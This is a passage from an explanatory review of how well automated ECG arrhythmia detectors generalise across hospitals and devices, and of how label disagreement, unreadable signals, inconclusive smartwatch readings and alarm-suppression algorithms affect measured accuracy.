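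Most of the false positives on CPSC 2018 came from right bundle branch block, AF and early atrial beats. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, 52.5% of the false positives had a conduction defect such as bundle branch block, and 25.8% had AF. These conditions can produce the two main signs of a ventricular beat, a wide QRS complex and early timing. Bundle branch block also caused errors in the much older software in UCSF's monitors, and a modern network has not removed the problem.

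The fall from 0.973 to 0.501 overstates the loss somewhat, because the first figure scores single beats and the second scores whole recordings. One wrongly flagged beat makes a whole recording a false positive. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary beats at random and each recording had 20 beats, about 4% of recordings without ventricular beats would get a flag. If one recording in ten had ventricular beats and the detector found 93% of those recordings, PPV would be about 72%. The change of unit could account for a good part of the drop, but not for errors that cluster in particular heart conditions. Some of the apparent errors on MIMIC-IV-ECG may also be mistakes in the labels, which a machine generated.

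Nicolson and colleagues found a separate failure in counting beats. The network classifies the ECG in patches of fixed length. A beat that straddles two patches would be counted twice, so the program counts neighbouring patches of the same class as one beat. This works while there are gaps between beats. When the heart speeds up, the RR interval shrinks towards the length of a patch, so neighbouring patches hold different beats and the program merges them into one.

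On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the program's beat counts had a correlation of 0.678 with the true counts, where 1 is perfect. Above 120 beats a minute, the correlation was −0.420, meaning that the count tended to fall as the heart went faster. A monitor with this fault would be least reliable for patients with fast heart rates, who are the most important to detect. Training the network to mark R peaks at the same time as it classified beats raised the correlation to 0.961 overall and 0.776 in fast rhythms, but bundle branch block and AF still caused false positives.

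### Holding out whole hospitals

Developers often have no outside data, so they estimate performance by cross-validation. They divide their recordings into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If they divide the recordings randomly, every hospital appears in both the training and test data. They can instead put each hospital's recordings in a separate part, so that each test uses a hospital absent from the training data.

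Leinonen and colleagues measured how well each method predicts performance somewhere new. They combined 103,438 twelve-lead ECGs from five sources (three Chinese, one American and one mainly German) and trained two neural networks and two simpler models to recognise 17 rhythms and other findings. They set one source aside completely, used both kinds of cross-validation on the other four, and then tested the final model on the source they had set aside. For each source *i*, the error of the estimate is

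eᵢ = (AUROC predicted by cross-validation) − (AUROC at the new source)

The bias is the average of these errors. A positive bias means the developer's estimates were too high on average. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) also reflects how much the errors vary between sources. The table gives both in percentage points of AUROC, averaged over the diagnoses.

| Model | Bias, random parts | Bias, sources held out | RMSE, random parts | RMSE, sources held out |
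|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +11.2 | −0.6 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| Transformer network | +4.0 | −3.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Logistic regression | +4.7 | less than +0.1 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +6.8 | +0.4 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

Splitting the data at random gave estimates that were too high for all four models. Holding out whole sources removed most of the bias. The transformer's estimate was then slightly too low. This is expected because each trial model is trained on one fewer source than the final model.

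Performance estimates based on data from a single source were also too high. Across five sources, four models and two ways of averaging, the ordinary estimate exceeded the average result on other sources in 39 of 40 cases. For the residual network, the excess ranged from 1.3 to 7.1 points, depending on the training source.

Even if the estimates are correct on average, they can be wrong for a particular hospital. The residual network's estimates were typically off by about 14 points even with sources held out. With only five sources, one unusual source can shift these figures a lot. A hospital has to test a detector on its own patients to know how well it will work for them. Ordinary cross-validation is still suitable for hospitals that jointly build a detector for their own use.

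In another experiment, a network identified the source of a recording from the ECG and the patient's age and sex with 97% accuracy. Always choosing the largest source would have given 42%, and using only the diagnoses gave 62.5%. The signal itself therefore contains strong clues to its source, which a detector could use to guess which diagnoses are likely. The experiment doesn't show that detectors do this, and some of the clues may be as trivial as the length of the recording.

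### The PhysioNet challenges

PhysioNet had already run large external tests as public competitions. Teams submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on recordings that nobody outside had seen. In 2020 the task was to recognise 27 diagnoses. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* reports one team's experience: its network scored 0.426 on the validation data and 0.298 on the full hidden test. That was still good enough for 12th place out of 41. (These scores weight mistakes by their clinical risk, so they are not accuracies.)

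The 2021 challenge was bigger, with 131,149 recordings from ten databases and 30 diagnoses. The organisers released 88,253 recordings for training and kept two American databases entirely hidden. They wanted to know whether detectors could perform as well with two leads as with twelve. According to Reyna and colleagues, performance varied more between databases than between sets of leads, so a change of hospital affected scores more than a reduction in leads.

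Cornely and Mirsky compared the top 15 teams' scores on each database. Of the two teams tied for fifth place, one scored 0.89 on CPSC, a source that also appeared in the training data, but only 0.31 on a hidden database from an undisclosed American institution. The other scored 0.59 on CPSC and 0.42 on the hidden database. Anyone choosing a detector for a new hospital should have preferred the second team's, despite the tie. None of the 15 teams scored above 0.54 on the hidden database.

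Part of the gap in scores between databases may come from differences in how difficult they are, rather than how familiar they were to the detectors, since the CPSC training recordings contain only six of the 30 scored diagnoses. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two teams, because both were tested on the same recordings.

The largest public external test of ECG software includes AF, flutter and early ventricular beats, but not VT, ventricular fibrillation, asystole or complete heart block. It therefore doesn't measure how well the software detects these life-threatening rhythms, which bedside alarms are meant to catch.

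### Detectors that kept their accuracy

Some detectors remain accurate on data from other sources. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography to Detect 23 Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2025) describes a network with an AUROC above 0.97, and sensitivity and specificity above 90%, for most of its arrhythmias. Results were comparable on 32,495 ECGs from three outside datasets, including CPSC 2018, where half of Nicolson and colleagues' flags were wrong.

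The two results use different measures, so they conflict less than they seem to. If one recording in ten contained ventricular beats, the 93% sensitivity and 50% PPV that Nicolson and colleagues reported would imply a specificity of about 90%, similar to the 2025 figures. A detector with the 2025 figures could also produce many false flags when a rhythm is rare.

Some of those false positives may have been early warnings of AF. After adjustment for age and sex, people whom the 2025 network wrongly flagged for AF were about 1.7 times as likely to develop it later as people it correctly cleared.

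Detectors that succeed elsewhere also differ in real ways from those that fail. The 2025 network worked at another hospital, but it was both trained and tested on twelve-lead ECGs, so it did not have to handle a different kind of device. Coppola and colleagues tested a change of device, which is harder. They fine-tuned seven published foundation models on hospital ECGs and ran them without further training on recordings from a handheld device and a patch. Average AUROC ranged from 41% to 81% on the handheld recordings and from 48% to 70% on the patch.

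Two leads often contain enough information for a detector, but only if it has been trained to work with them. In the 2021 challenge, scores changed by less than 2% between twelve leads and two, but the teams knew in advance which leads to expect and trained for them. When Coppola and colleagues removed leads from hospital recordings without retraining, the seven models lost 12 to 35 points of AUROC on average.

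Accuracy also depends on the type of rhythm. AF disturbs the timing of beats, which is visible in any lead. Coppola and colleagues' own model, RELAY, which processes only the leads present, reached an AUROC of 91.5% for AF on the patch. For early atrial beats, which a detector must recognise partly from the small P wave, none of the eight models got above 58%.

Thresholds transfer to new devices worst of all. Coppola and colleagues set each model's AF threshold to give 90% specificity on hospital ECGs, then kept it unchanged for other devices. On the handheld recordings, four of the seven published models flagged almost everything as AF, with specificities of 0% to 6%. The other three detected at most 11% of the AF. RELAY did best, but its specificity was 41% on the handheld device and 73% on the patch, both well below the intended 90%.

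The researchers partly fixed this failure by choosing thresholds on hospital recordings cut down to lead I, the lead that the handheld device approximates. With no change to the network, the average of sensitivity and specificity for one published model, ECG-JEPA, rose from about 50%, no better than chance, to 80%, which was better than RELAY. A good AUROC on outside data shows that a detector could work there, but somebody still has to set and check a threshold for the new device.

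### Whether large-scale pretraining narrows the loss

Foundation models should generalise better than a detector trained on MIT-BIH, since their training data covers far more patients and machines. *OpenECG* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1.2 million recordings from nine centres, leaving out one dataset at a time. Pretraining on diverse datasets improved results on the dataset left out. For two of the three pretraining methods, though, the gains levelled off after 60–70% of the data, so adding more recordings of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap in performance on new datasets.

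*Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight foundation models on 26 tasks. Only three consistently beat a good conventional network at reading adult ECGs. A model with 3.8 million parameters led in five of the seven task categories, ahead of models with more than 90 million. The clearest benefit of foundation models was that they needed fewer labelled recordings. With small training sets, the three examined for this matched the conventional network using between about a tenth and three-fifths as many.

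That benchmark fine-tunes each model on the same dataset used to test it, so it measures how well a model adapts to a dataset rather than how well it performs without fine-tuning. Some models had also been pretrained on datasets in the benchmark. HuBERT-ECG, for example, was pretrained on PTB-XL, CPSC 2018 and several others. Its pretraining used the signals but not the diagnoses, which is less serious than training on test labels, but tests on those datasets are no longer fully external.

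Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, excluded models pretrained on the test data. The leading models performed almost equally well on PTB-XL, with AUROCs between 0.923 and 0.931. Their own model, xECG, had the best overall score across the benchmark's tasks, but when Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned it to detect ventricular beats, its PPV on new recordings was 50%. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues for also examining whether a model's internal representations group recordings by disease or by source dataset.

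The most relevant evidence for monitoring comes from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam. In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues (2026) tested a public foundation model on 592 physician-labelled ten-second segments from 226 patients. The downloaded version, which was already fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV-ECG, found 96.5% of the atrial fibrillation (AF), but only 36% of its AF flags were correct.

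Galanty and colleagues then fine-tuned the same pretrained network on two public datasets with more consistent labels. PPV rose to 87%, sensitivity fell to 77%, and F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.81. Adding 8,500 local segments, with rhythm labels from nurses' routine notes, raised F1 to 0.83. They attribute the improvement largely to better labels. But the new version also had to recognise only two rhythms instead of 17, and used thresholds chosen for those two, so better labels may not explain all of the improvement.

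Pretraining therefore makes a detector easier to adapt, but it has not yet removed the need to adapt it. In the Amsterdam result, getting mostly correct flags still meant missing nearly a quarter of the AF segments.

### Children, pacemakers and other gaps

A detector with good average results can still work badly for some groups of patients. Children are the best-documented case. Warych, Zabłocki and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable and Portable Electrocardiographic Devices as Modern Cardiac Telemetry Solutions in Pediatrics*, reviewed 30 studies of handheld recorders, watches and patches. The recordings were usually good, and clinicians could interpret 90–96% of those in the handheld studies. Clinicians could also make accurate diagnoses from watch recordings, but the automatic readings were unreliable, especially for fast rhythms and conduction problems.

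The electrodes evidently work in children, so most of the errors come from software built for adults. Children's hearts beat faster, and their arrhythmias more often come from conditions present at birth. A heart rate above 120 beats per minute is normal in a baby, but Nicolson and colleagues' first program stopped counting accurately above that rate. In one of the reviewed studies, a handheld device reported "possible AF" in four children who turned out to have harmless variations.

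The largest watch makers limit the ECG feature to people aged 22 or over. The maker of the KardiaMobile handheld recorder says it has not tested the device in children, and its app doesn't accept an age below 18. Doctors who use it for a child have to read the trace themselves. Better software for children looks feasible, because one of the models in Al-Masud and colleagues' benchmark beat the conventional network on children's ECGs after fine-tuning, although its pretraining data included no children.

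Evidence on pacemakers is thinner. The handheld device in the same study sometimes classified a paced rhythm as AF, but only three of the children had pacemakers. In Amsterdam, the fine-tuned model classified some paced rhythms as normal. These mistakes are hard to count because test sets contain so few paced patients. Researchers routinely drop paced patients from MIT-BIH, and paced rhythm appears in only 1,481 of the 88,253 training recordings from the 2021 challenge. Nearly all of those 1,481 come from two databases. Leinonen and colleagues included a diagnosis only if at least four of their five sources had 50 or more examples, which ruled out paced rhythm.

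Galanty and colleagues found little difference in performance between men and women. Results for AF varied more with age, but some age groups were too small to tell a real difference from chance.

Differences in accuracy by ethnicity remain largely unmeasured. The challenge databases give patients' age and sex but not their ethnicity, so researchers cannot use them to calculate results for each ethnic group. Country is a poor substitute, and the ten databases come from China, Russia, Europe and the United States, with none from Africa, South America or South Asia.

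## Disputed labels and unreadable signals

Every score so far measures agreement with reference labels that are assumed to be correct. But people assign these labels by reading the traces, and experts often read the same trace differently. Some stretches are too noisy for anyone to label, so testers have to decide how to score them. Either problem can change a detector's measured sensitivity by ten or twenty percentage points.

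### How often experts agree

Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between two very experienced cardiologists in a British screening study, *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*. People aged 65 and over recorded a 30-second ECG at home four times a day by holding a small device between their thumbs. Software and then a nurse screened out everyone with no sign of atrial fibrillation. The cardiologists separately reviewed the ECGs of the remaining 190 people.

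| | Cardiologist 2: AF | Cardiologist 2: not AF | Cardiologist 2: cannot exclude AF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist 1: AF | 44 | 26 | 2 | 72 |
| Cardiologist 1: not AF | 5 | 78 | 4 | 87 |
| Cardiologist 1: cannot exclude AF | 1 | 26 | 4 | 31 |
| Total | 50 | 130 | 10 | 190 |

They gave the same answer for 126 people, or 66%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this:

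κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two cardiologists would agree if each assigned diagnoses at random, at their usual rates. Cardiologist 1 diagnosed AF in 72 of 190 people and cardiologist 2 in 50 of 190, so both would say AF by chance in (72/190) × (50/190), or 10.0%, of cases. The same calculation gives 31.3% for "not AF" and 0.9% for "cannot exclude AF", for a total of 42.2%. Observed agreement was 66.3%, so kappa is (0.663 − 0.422) / (1 − 0.422), or 0.42. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate.

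For single recordings, the two agreed 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51 because most recordings did not show AF, which made chance agreement high. Among recordings where the software had detected no sign of AF, they agreed 92.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.23.

These 190 people were the hard cases. Assuming the cardiologists would have agreed that none of the other 1,951 participants had AF, agreement across the whole study would be 97% and kappa about 0.60. The two also looked at different evidence, since one labelled 1,996 of these people's recordings and the other labelled 4,411. Even so, one cardiologist diagnosed AF and the other ruled it out in 31 people, while both diagnosed it in 44.

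The cardiologists agreed much more on recordings of adequate quality (kappa 0.55) than on poor ones (kappa 0.13). They also agreed more when there were more recordings, on 80% of the people with at least 67 adequate recordings and 53% of those with fewer.

Agreement is much better on twelve-lead ECGs. Hibbitt and colleagues cite an earlier screening trial in which cardiologists disagreed on only 7 of 2,592 ECGs. For single-lead recordings, they list kappas from 0.28 to 0.94, with the lowest values outside hospitals. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled kappa of 0.83 for watch recordings, but most of the studies it combined took place in hospitals or clinics.

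Disagreement over labels also depends on the rhythm. In *Validation of a novel smartphone-based photoplethysmographic method for ambulatory heart rhythm diagnostics* (2024), readers labelled 18,005 single-lead recordings. One reader saw a normal rhythm in 2.4% of the recordings labelled AF and in 29.6% of those labelled atrial flutter. The Kuopio network also did much worse on flutter from a single lead, so the signal probably explains part of the difficulty with flutter.

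### What label errors do to a score

A detector that copied cardiologist 2 exactly would find 44 of the 72 people cardiologist 1 labelled as having AF, a sensitivity of 61%. One that copied cardiologist 1 would find 44 of the 50 people cardiologist 2 labelled as having AF, or 88%, but neither figure shows which cardiologist was right.

In a made-up example where the truth is known, a perfect detector is tested on 1,000 recordings. The reader who labelled them missed 10% of the AF and wrongly labelled 1% of the other recordings as AF.

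| | 100 recordings have AF | 10 recordings have AF |
|---|---|---|
| AF labelled as AF | 90 | 9 |
| AF labelled as something else | 10 | 1 |
| Other rhythms labelled as AF | 9 | about 10 |
| Measured sensitivity of the perfect detector | 90 / 99 = 91% | 9 / 19 = 47% |
| Measured PPV of the perfect detector | 90 / 100 = 90% | 9 / 10 = 90% |

Label errors therefore limit how well even a perfect detector can score, and the limit on measured sensitivity falls quickly as the event gets rarer. When AF is rare, most of the AF labels in the test set are wrong, even though the reader is right about 99% of the time.

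Label errors can also raise a detector's score. A detector that reproduced all of this reader's mistakes would have a measured sensitivity of 100% but a true sensitivity of 90%. In the first column, any detector with a measured sensitivity of 97% must have repeated at least six of the reader's nine false labels. Detectors and labels can share errors when the same people label the training and test data, or when readers start from a program's output and correct only what looks wrong.

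### Panels and second signals

The usual remedy is to have several readers label each recording. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. But on a confusing recording, where each reader is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. A panel therefore corrects careless mistakes but does much less about traces that mislead everyone, and this applies to the DeepRhythmAI panels too.

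Comparisons with twelve-lead ECGs suggest that panels read single-lead recordings more accurately than individual cardiologists do. In a hospital study cited by Hibbitt and colleagues, two senior cardiologists read the recordings and a third settled their disagreements. The panel detected 98% of the AF visible on twelve-lead ECGs, with a specificity of 99%. The corresponding figures for individual cardiologists in another study cited by Hibbitt and colleagues were 77% and 73%. The patients and recordings differed between the studies, so the use of a panel may not explain the whole difference.

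A second signal is more useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. Arterial pressure can settle whether a flat ECG trace means a stopped heart, as in the UCSF alarm study, but it can't reliably tell AF from flutter. A twelve-lead ECG usually can, if it covers the same period as the disputed recording. AF comes and goes, so a correct reading of a twelve-lead ECG taken ten minutes earlier can still be the wrong label for that recording.

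The strictest check on an ECG diagnosis is a recording from wires inside the heart. Warych and colleagues describe a study of children having a procedure to treat fast heart rhythms, during which doctors could establish the exact mechanism. Two types of supraventricular tachycardia were correctly distinguished from handheld device recordings in only 59% to 76% of cases, depending on how the device was placed on the chest. This check is only possible in patients who need the procedure anyway.

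### False flags that may have been right

Labels may also be wrong because the disease was not yet apparent. This may explain why people whom the 2025 network had wrongly flagged later developed AF at 1.69 times the rate of people it had correctly cleared (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.59). *Development of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography to Detect 23 Cardiac Arrhythmias* also reports that their rate of heart failure was 1.73 times as high and their death rate 1.40 times as high.

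There are three plausible explanations. Some of these people may have had AF on the original ECG that the human reader missed. Others may have had early changes in the atria that the network detected before AF began. Or the network may have responded to other signs of a diseased heart, such as frequent early beats, which would explain why heart failure rose by about as much as AF. The study adjusted for age and sex, but that doesn't rule out the third explanation.

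The results don't separate the three. To do that, cardiologists would have to re-read the flagged ECGs alongside unflagged ones, without knowing which were which or what happened to the patients. Some of the flags were likely early or missed disease, but probably a minority. If 5% of the correctly cleared group later developed AF, a rate 1.69 times as high would mean that about 8% of the flagged group did over the same period. A flag of this kind might justify a longer recording, but it doesn't justify treating the person for AF.

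### Checking whether a signal is readable

A detector needs to recognise signal that it should not interpret. The simplest checks look for physical faults. If the voltage hardly changes for a second or more, an electrode has probably come off. If the voltage stays at the highest or lowest value the recorder can store, the amplifier is saturated and the real wave is lost. These checks need little computation and are easy to understand, but asystole also produces a nearly flat line, so many monitors pass a tiny current through the electrodes to test whether they are still attached.

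Another method runs two beat finders that respond differently to noise. On a clean signal, they mark the same beats. On a noisy one, the more sensitive program marks many extra "beats", so the share of beats on which they agree works as a quality score:

quality = beats found by both / beats found by either

If one program finds 12 beats in ten seconds, the other finds 18, and 10 of these match, the quality score is 10 / (12 + 18 − 10), or 50%. Comparing two leads in the same way can reveal a problem with a single electrode. However, the programs may also disagree because the rhythm is unusual, as in ventricular fibrillation, which has no distinct beats to detect. A patient whose QRS complexes are tiny in one lead, like the one who set off 45% of the UCSF alarms, could also get a low score even if the electrodes are working properly.

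Learned quality scores come from models trained to match human judgements of signal quality, using many such measurements or the raw waveform. They can recognise noise that no simple rule describes, but they also reproduce the labellers' judgements, including any mistakes. If few of the "good" training examples contain VT, the model may learn to classify VT as noise.

Human judgements of signal quality are also unreliable. Of the 18,005 recordings above, 882 had a final label of "insufficient quality", and the readers had disagreed about quality on 667. In the British screening study, at least one cardiologist called 94 recordings poor and the software rejected 67. Together they flagged 139 different recordings, so only 22 were on both lists. Noting quality was optional for the cardiologists, which partly explains the mismatch.

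The MIT-BIH noise stress test, from the 1980s, avoids this problem. Its developers recorded baseline drift, muscle noise and electrode-movement noise from active volunteers, with electrodes placed where the heartbeat barely showed. They then added the electrode-movement noise, usually the hardest to filter out, to two clean recordings, at levels ranging from about 1/250 of the ECG's power to about four times its power. Cardiologists had labelled the beats before the noise was added, so the labels stay correct even where nobody could read the noisy signal. But all the heartbeats come from two patients, so the test covers few rhythms.

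In PhysioNet's 2011 challenge, teams wrote mobile phone programs to tell a health worker on the spot whether a ten-second, twelve-lead ECG was good enough to interpret. The best programs agreed with volunteers' grades about 93% of the time. Roughly 77% of the training recordings were acceptable, so a program that accepted every recording would have scored about 77%. The challenge did not measure whether the rejected recordings contained arrhythmias, which is what staff in a monitoring unit would most want to know.

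### Artefact read as VT, and VT dismissed as artefact

Tremor and shivering can look like fast ventricular tachycardia on an ECG because they shake the electrodes at about the same rate, a few times a second, and can produce waves just as wide. A careful reader checks whether normal QRS complexes continue through the disturbance at their earlier spacing, whether any lead stayed clean, or whether the pulse wave is undisturbed. A beat classifier that reads one lead can use only the first of these checks.

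Case reports support Harvey's warning about unnecessary treatment. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999, Knight and colleagues described patients whose doctors had mistaken artefact for VT. Some of the patients had an unnecessary cardiac catheterisation, and one received an implanted defibrillator.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss real VT as artefact. Software can do this when a quality check suspends analysis during the arrhythmia, and staff can do it after seeing too many false alarms. The risk is highest during cardiac arrest, when a seizure or chest compressions can shake the electrodes and distort the signal.

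Nobody knows how common this is, partly because there is nothing to review when an alarm doesn't sound. A developer can at least run the quality check on labelled recordings of VT and ventricular fibrillation and report how much of each it rejects. A check that rejects only 3% of all signal is still harmful if that 3% includes a fifth of the VT.

### How unreadable recordings affect the score

Leaving out unreadable signal raises measured sensitivity, and the size of the effect is easy to work out if a detector raises no flags in the stretches it skips:

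overall sensitivity = sensitivity on readable signal × share of events in readable signal

If a detector finds 98% of events in readable signal, but one event in five falls in unreadable signal, it finds 0.98 × 0.80, or 78%, of all events. The 0.80 is the share of events that fall in readable signal. It can't be inferred from the share of recording time that was unreadable, even if that was only 5%, because events and noise may occur at the same time.

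Watches provide the best evidence, because their software explicitly marks many recordings as unclassified. *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing* (2025) used three scoring methods on the same Apple Watch recordings from 296 people at an Irish hospital.

| How the study treated inconclusive readings | Sensitivity for AF | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left them out | 96.1% | 97.9% |
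| Counted them as wrong | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Allowed up to three attempts | 92.2% | 91.0% |

The percentages fit a group of 64 people with AF, of whom the watch got 50 right and 2 wrong and gave no answer for 12. The paper prefers the third method, since a person who gets an inconclusive reading can try again. That is reasonable when the cause is a loose grip. It helps less when the cause is permanent, and Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, found that many causes are. Of 28 inconclusive Apple Watch readings, 17 contained artefact, but 9 came from people with slow conduction in the ventricles and 7 from people with a pacemaker at work. (Some had more than one cause.)

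Older studies show the same pattern. In one from 2022, which *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* (2025) reviews, the watch's sensitivity was 94.6% with repeats allowed and 66.2% with unclassified readings counted as wrong. *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* (2022) tested 100 people in AF: the Apple Watch recognised 87, called 7 normal and left 6 unclassified. That is 87% of everyone, or 93% without the unclassified readings. (The paper prints 99% for the second figure, but its own counts show that it swapped sensitivity and specificity.)

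Most inconclusive recordings are perfectly readable to a person.

| Source | Software gave no rhythm | Clinicians could not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Iqhrammullah and colleagues, studies up to June 2024 | 15% (Apple Watch 20%) | 3% |
| Weidlich and colleagues, four devices | 14–17% | about 1% |
| The 2022 Apple Watch study, first attempts | 27.9% | 1.6% |

An "inconclusive" result usually means that the program did not classify the recording, sometimes by design. Manufacturers' software generally gives no verdict when the heart rate is below 50 beats per minute or above a limit somewhere between 100 and 150, although AF often causes a fast heart rate.

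The most recent large set of figures comes from a London trial in people who had had a procedure to treat AF. In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026) checked the first 1,093 Apple Watch recordings that patients sent in. The watch left 342 of them (31.3%) unclassified, and experts read 52% of those as AF. When the watch labelled a recording AF, it was right 96% of the time. These figures imply that the watch labelled only about 70% of all the AF recordings as AF, or about 97% of those it classified.

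But patients were more likely to send in recordings that the watch had found abnormal or inconclusive. The paper's other counts imply that about 2,700 of roughly 20,000 recordings were unclassified, so the rate in everyday use was nearer 13%. Patients repeated the ECG on the same day after 89% of unclassified readings. Ahluwalia and colleagues report that the repeat produced a clear result 69% of the time, but the 1,072 successes they count are only 45% of the 2,371 repeated readings.

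Supervision also affects how many recordings are usable. The software rejected 3.6% of recordings in the British screening study, but under 1% in a Swedish study that used the same device and trained people at a screening centre. In Warych and colleagues' review, artefact appeared in 7% to 35% of children's handheld recordings, and was more common in younger children and without supervision. Two children could not record at first because they had talcum powder on their skin from climbing. A test in which a nurse watches every recording will miss problems like these.

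### PulseAI's software for watch ECGs

Several groups are trying to build software that rejects fewer recordings. In November 2026, PulseAI (2026), a Belfast company, announced that the FDA had cleared its AI model for analysing arrhythmias in ECGs from wearables. Love Ballymena's *NI AI firm secures US clearance for technology to improve heart rhythm* (2026) reports that the model is meant to help clinicians use watch recordings and spend less time on unclear ones.

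The article cites the Irish study, which also ran PulseAI's network on the Apple Watch recordings. The network produced 92% fewer inconclusive readings than the watch. With the remaining inconclusive readings counted as wrong, its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 96.1%, a large improvement over the watch's 78.1% and 81.0%. But 98.4% probably means 63 of 64 people, so the true sensitivity could be as low as about 92%. PulseAI also helped fund the study.

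In an earlier test with less favorable results, Weidlich and colleagues, some of whom worked for PulseAI, recorded 206 heart patients in Basel on four devices. The company had trained the network on more than a million ECGs, none from a watch or handheld device. The network reduced inconclusive readings to 1.2% and raised specificity on the Apple Watch from 83% to 95%. Its sensitivity on the Apple Watch was 86%, compared with 81% for the watch's own software, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cardiologists reading the same recordings found 98% of the AF.

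Only one of the network's Apple Watch readings in Basel was inconclusive, so nearly all of the roughly eight people whose AF it missed there got a definite wrong answer. That can be worse than no answer, because someone who sees "normal" probably won't try again or ask a doctor, as they might after seeing "inconclusive". Developers who reduce inconclusive readings should therefore report how many became correct answers and how many became wrong ones.

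Both studies tested only AF detection, using hospital recordings. They provide no evidence on how well the software detects other arrhythmias or how well it works on recordings people make at home.

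## Whether false alarms can be silenced without losing true ones

The UCSF nurses judged alarms after the event by looking at the patient's other signals. Software can make a similar check before an alarm sounds. The monitor keeps its own detector, and a second algorithm examines the last few seconds of the ECG, arterial pressure and pulse wave, then allows or suppresses the alarm. Most of this work concerns VT, for which Drew and colleagues counted 3,352 false alarms in a month. In published tests, the best algorithms remove most false VT alarms but also silence some real ones.

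### What the pulse can and cannot show

During VT the ventricles have little time to fill, so each beat pumps less blood. Arterial pressure usually drops, and the pulse wave from the oxygen sensor shrinks or becomes uneven. A shaken electrode disturbs the ECG but not the circulation. If the ECG appears to show VT at 180 beats a minute while the pressure wave continues at 75 with its normal height, the alarm is almost certainly false.

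In *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, the web page of a public competition, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) supplied a simple program for suppressing false alarms. It checks that the blood pressure wave is of good quality, calculates the heart rate from it, and suppresses any alarm that doesn't fit that rate. If there is no pressure signal, it uses the pulse wave instead. They warn that this approach is particularly unsuitable for ventricular tachycardia (VT).

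This probably has several causes. In real VT, some beats may be too weak to produce a pulse, so the pulse rate can stay below 100 and the program would suppress a true alarm. A run of five beats may end within three seconds, before the blood pressure has changed much. The program also can't identify every false alarm from the pulse. In a patient with atrial fibrillation and a wide QRS complex, the heart really is beating fast, and only the ECG shows that the rhythm is not VT.

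According to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, a 2008 algorithm used arterial pressure to suppress 59.7% of false arrhythmia alarms. It also suppressed 9.4% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms, but no true alarms of any other type.

### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

The competition used 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, with monitors from three manufacturers. They covered five life-threatening arrhythmias, and nearly half were VT alarms. The organisers released 750 for training and kept 500 hidden for the test. They ranked the 38 teams by this score:

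score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

Here TP is the number of true alarms let through, FN the true alarms silenced, TN the false alarms silenced, and FP the false alarms let through. Each silenced true alarm adds five times as much to the denominator as a false alarm let through.

The fivefold penalty for silencing a true alarm is milder than it looks. If 30 of 100 alarms are true, an algorithm that lets them all through, which is equivalent to leaving the monitor unchanged, scores 30. An algorithm that silences them all scores slightly higher, at 70 / (70 + 5 × 30), or 32. The score is useful for comparing good algorithms, but a high score does not show that an algorithm is safe.

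In *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) report that the winning program, which relied on hand-written rules, kept 92% of true alarms and removed 88% of false ones, for a score of 81.39. A vote among the 13 best entries scored 84.26, but the organisers chose the number 13 after seeing the test results.

VT was the hardest alarm for the leading teams. The third-placed program kept only 69% of true VT alarms, according to *Detection of false arrhythmia alarms* (2016). The program's developers later raised this to 81%, but the share of false alarms removed fell from 95% to 69%. Its overall competition score dropped from 79.02 to 74.28, even though it silenced fewer true VT alarms.

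Programs did better in a second event, where they could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm. One kept 99% of true alarms while removing 80% of false ones. Clifford and colleagues suggest that this might justify reconsidering the US standard's limit on alarm delay. But a patient in sustained VT may need a shock within three minutes, and a 30-second wait would use up a sixth of that time.

### The VTaC benchmark

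The challenge's training set has only about 340 VT alarms. *VTaC*, by Lehman, Moody and colleagues, introduced a much larger public set in 2023, with 5,037 VT alarms from three manufacturers' monitors in intensive care units at three US hospitals. Of these alarms, 28.6% are true. UCSF has a set of more than 18,000 labelled VT alarms, but they come from one hospital and one manufacturer's monitors, and outside researchers can't use the set.

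VTaC contains alarms drawn at random from recordings made between 2013 and 2022, with at most five from each recording. At least two of six experts labelled each alarm independently. They counted an alarm as true if it showed five or more ventricular beats in a row at over 100 a minute. The first two experts disagreed on 21% of the 5,742 alarms they reviewed, and a discussion or a third expert settled about two-thirds of those disagreements.

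The researchers then removed 705 alarms, about one in eight: 392 with unresolved disagreements, 211 that were unreadable and 102 that the experts could not decide on. Leaving out the difficult alarms makes the test easier than real use.

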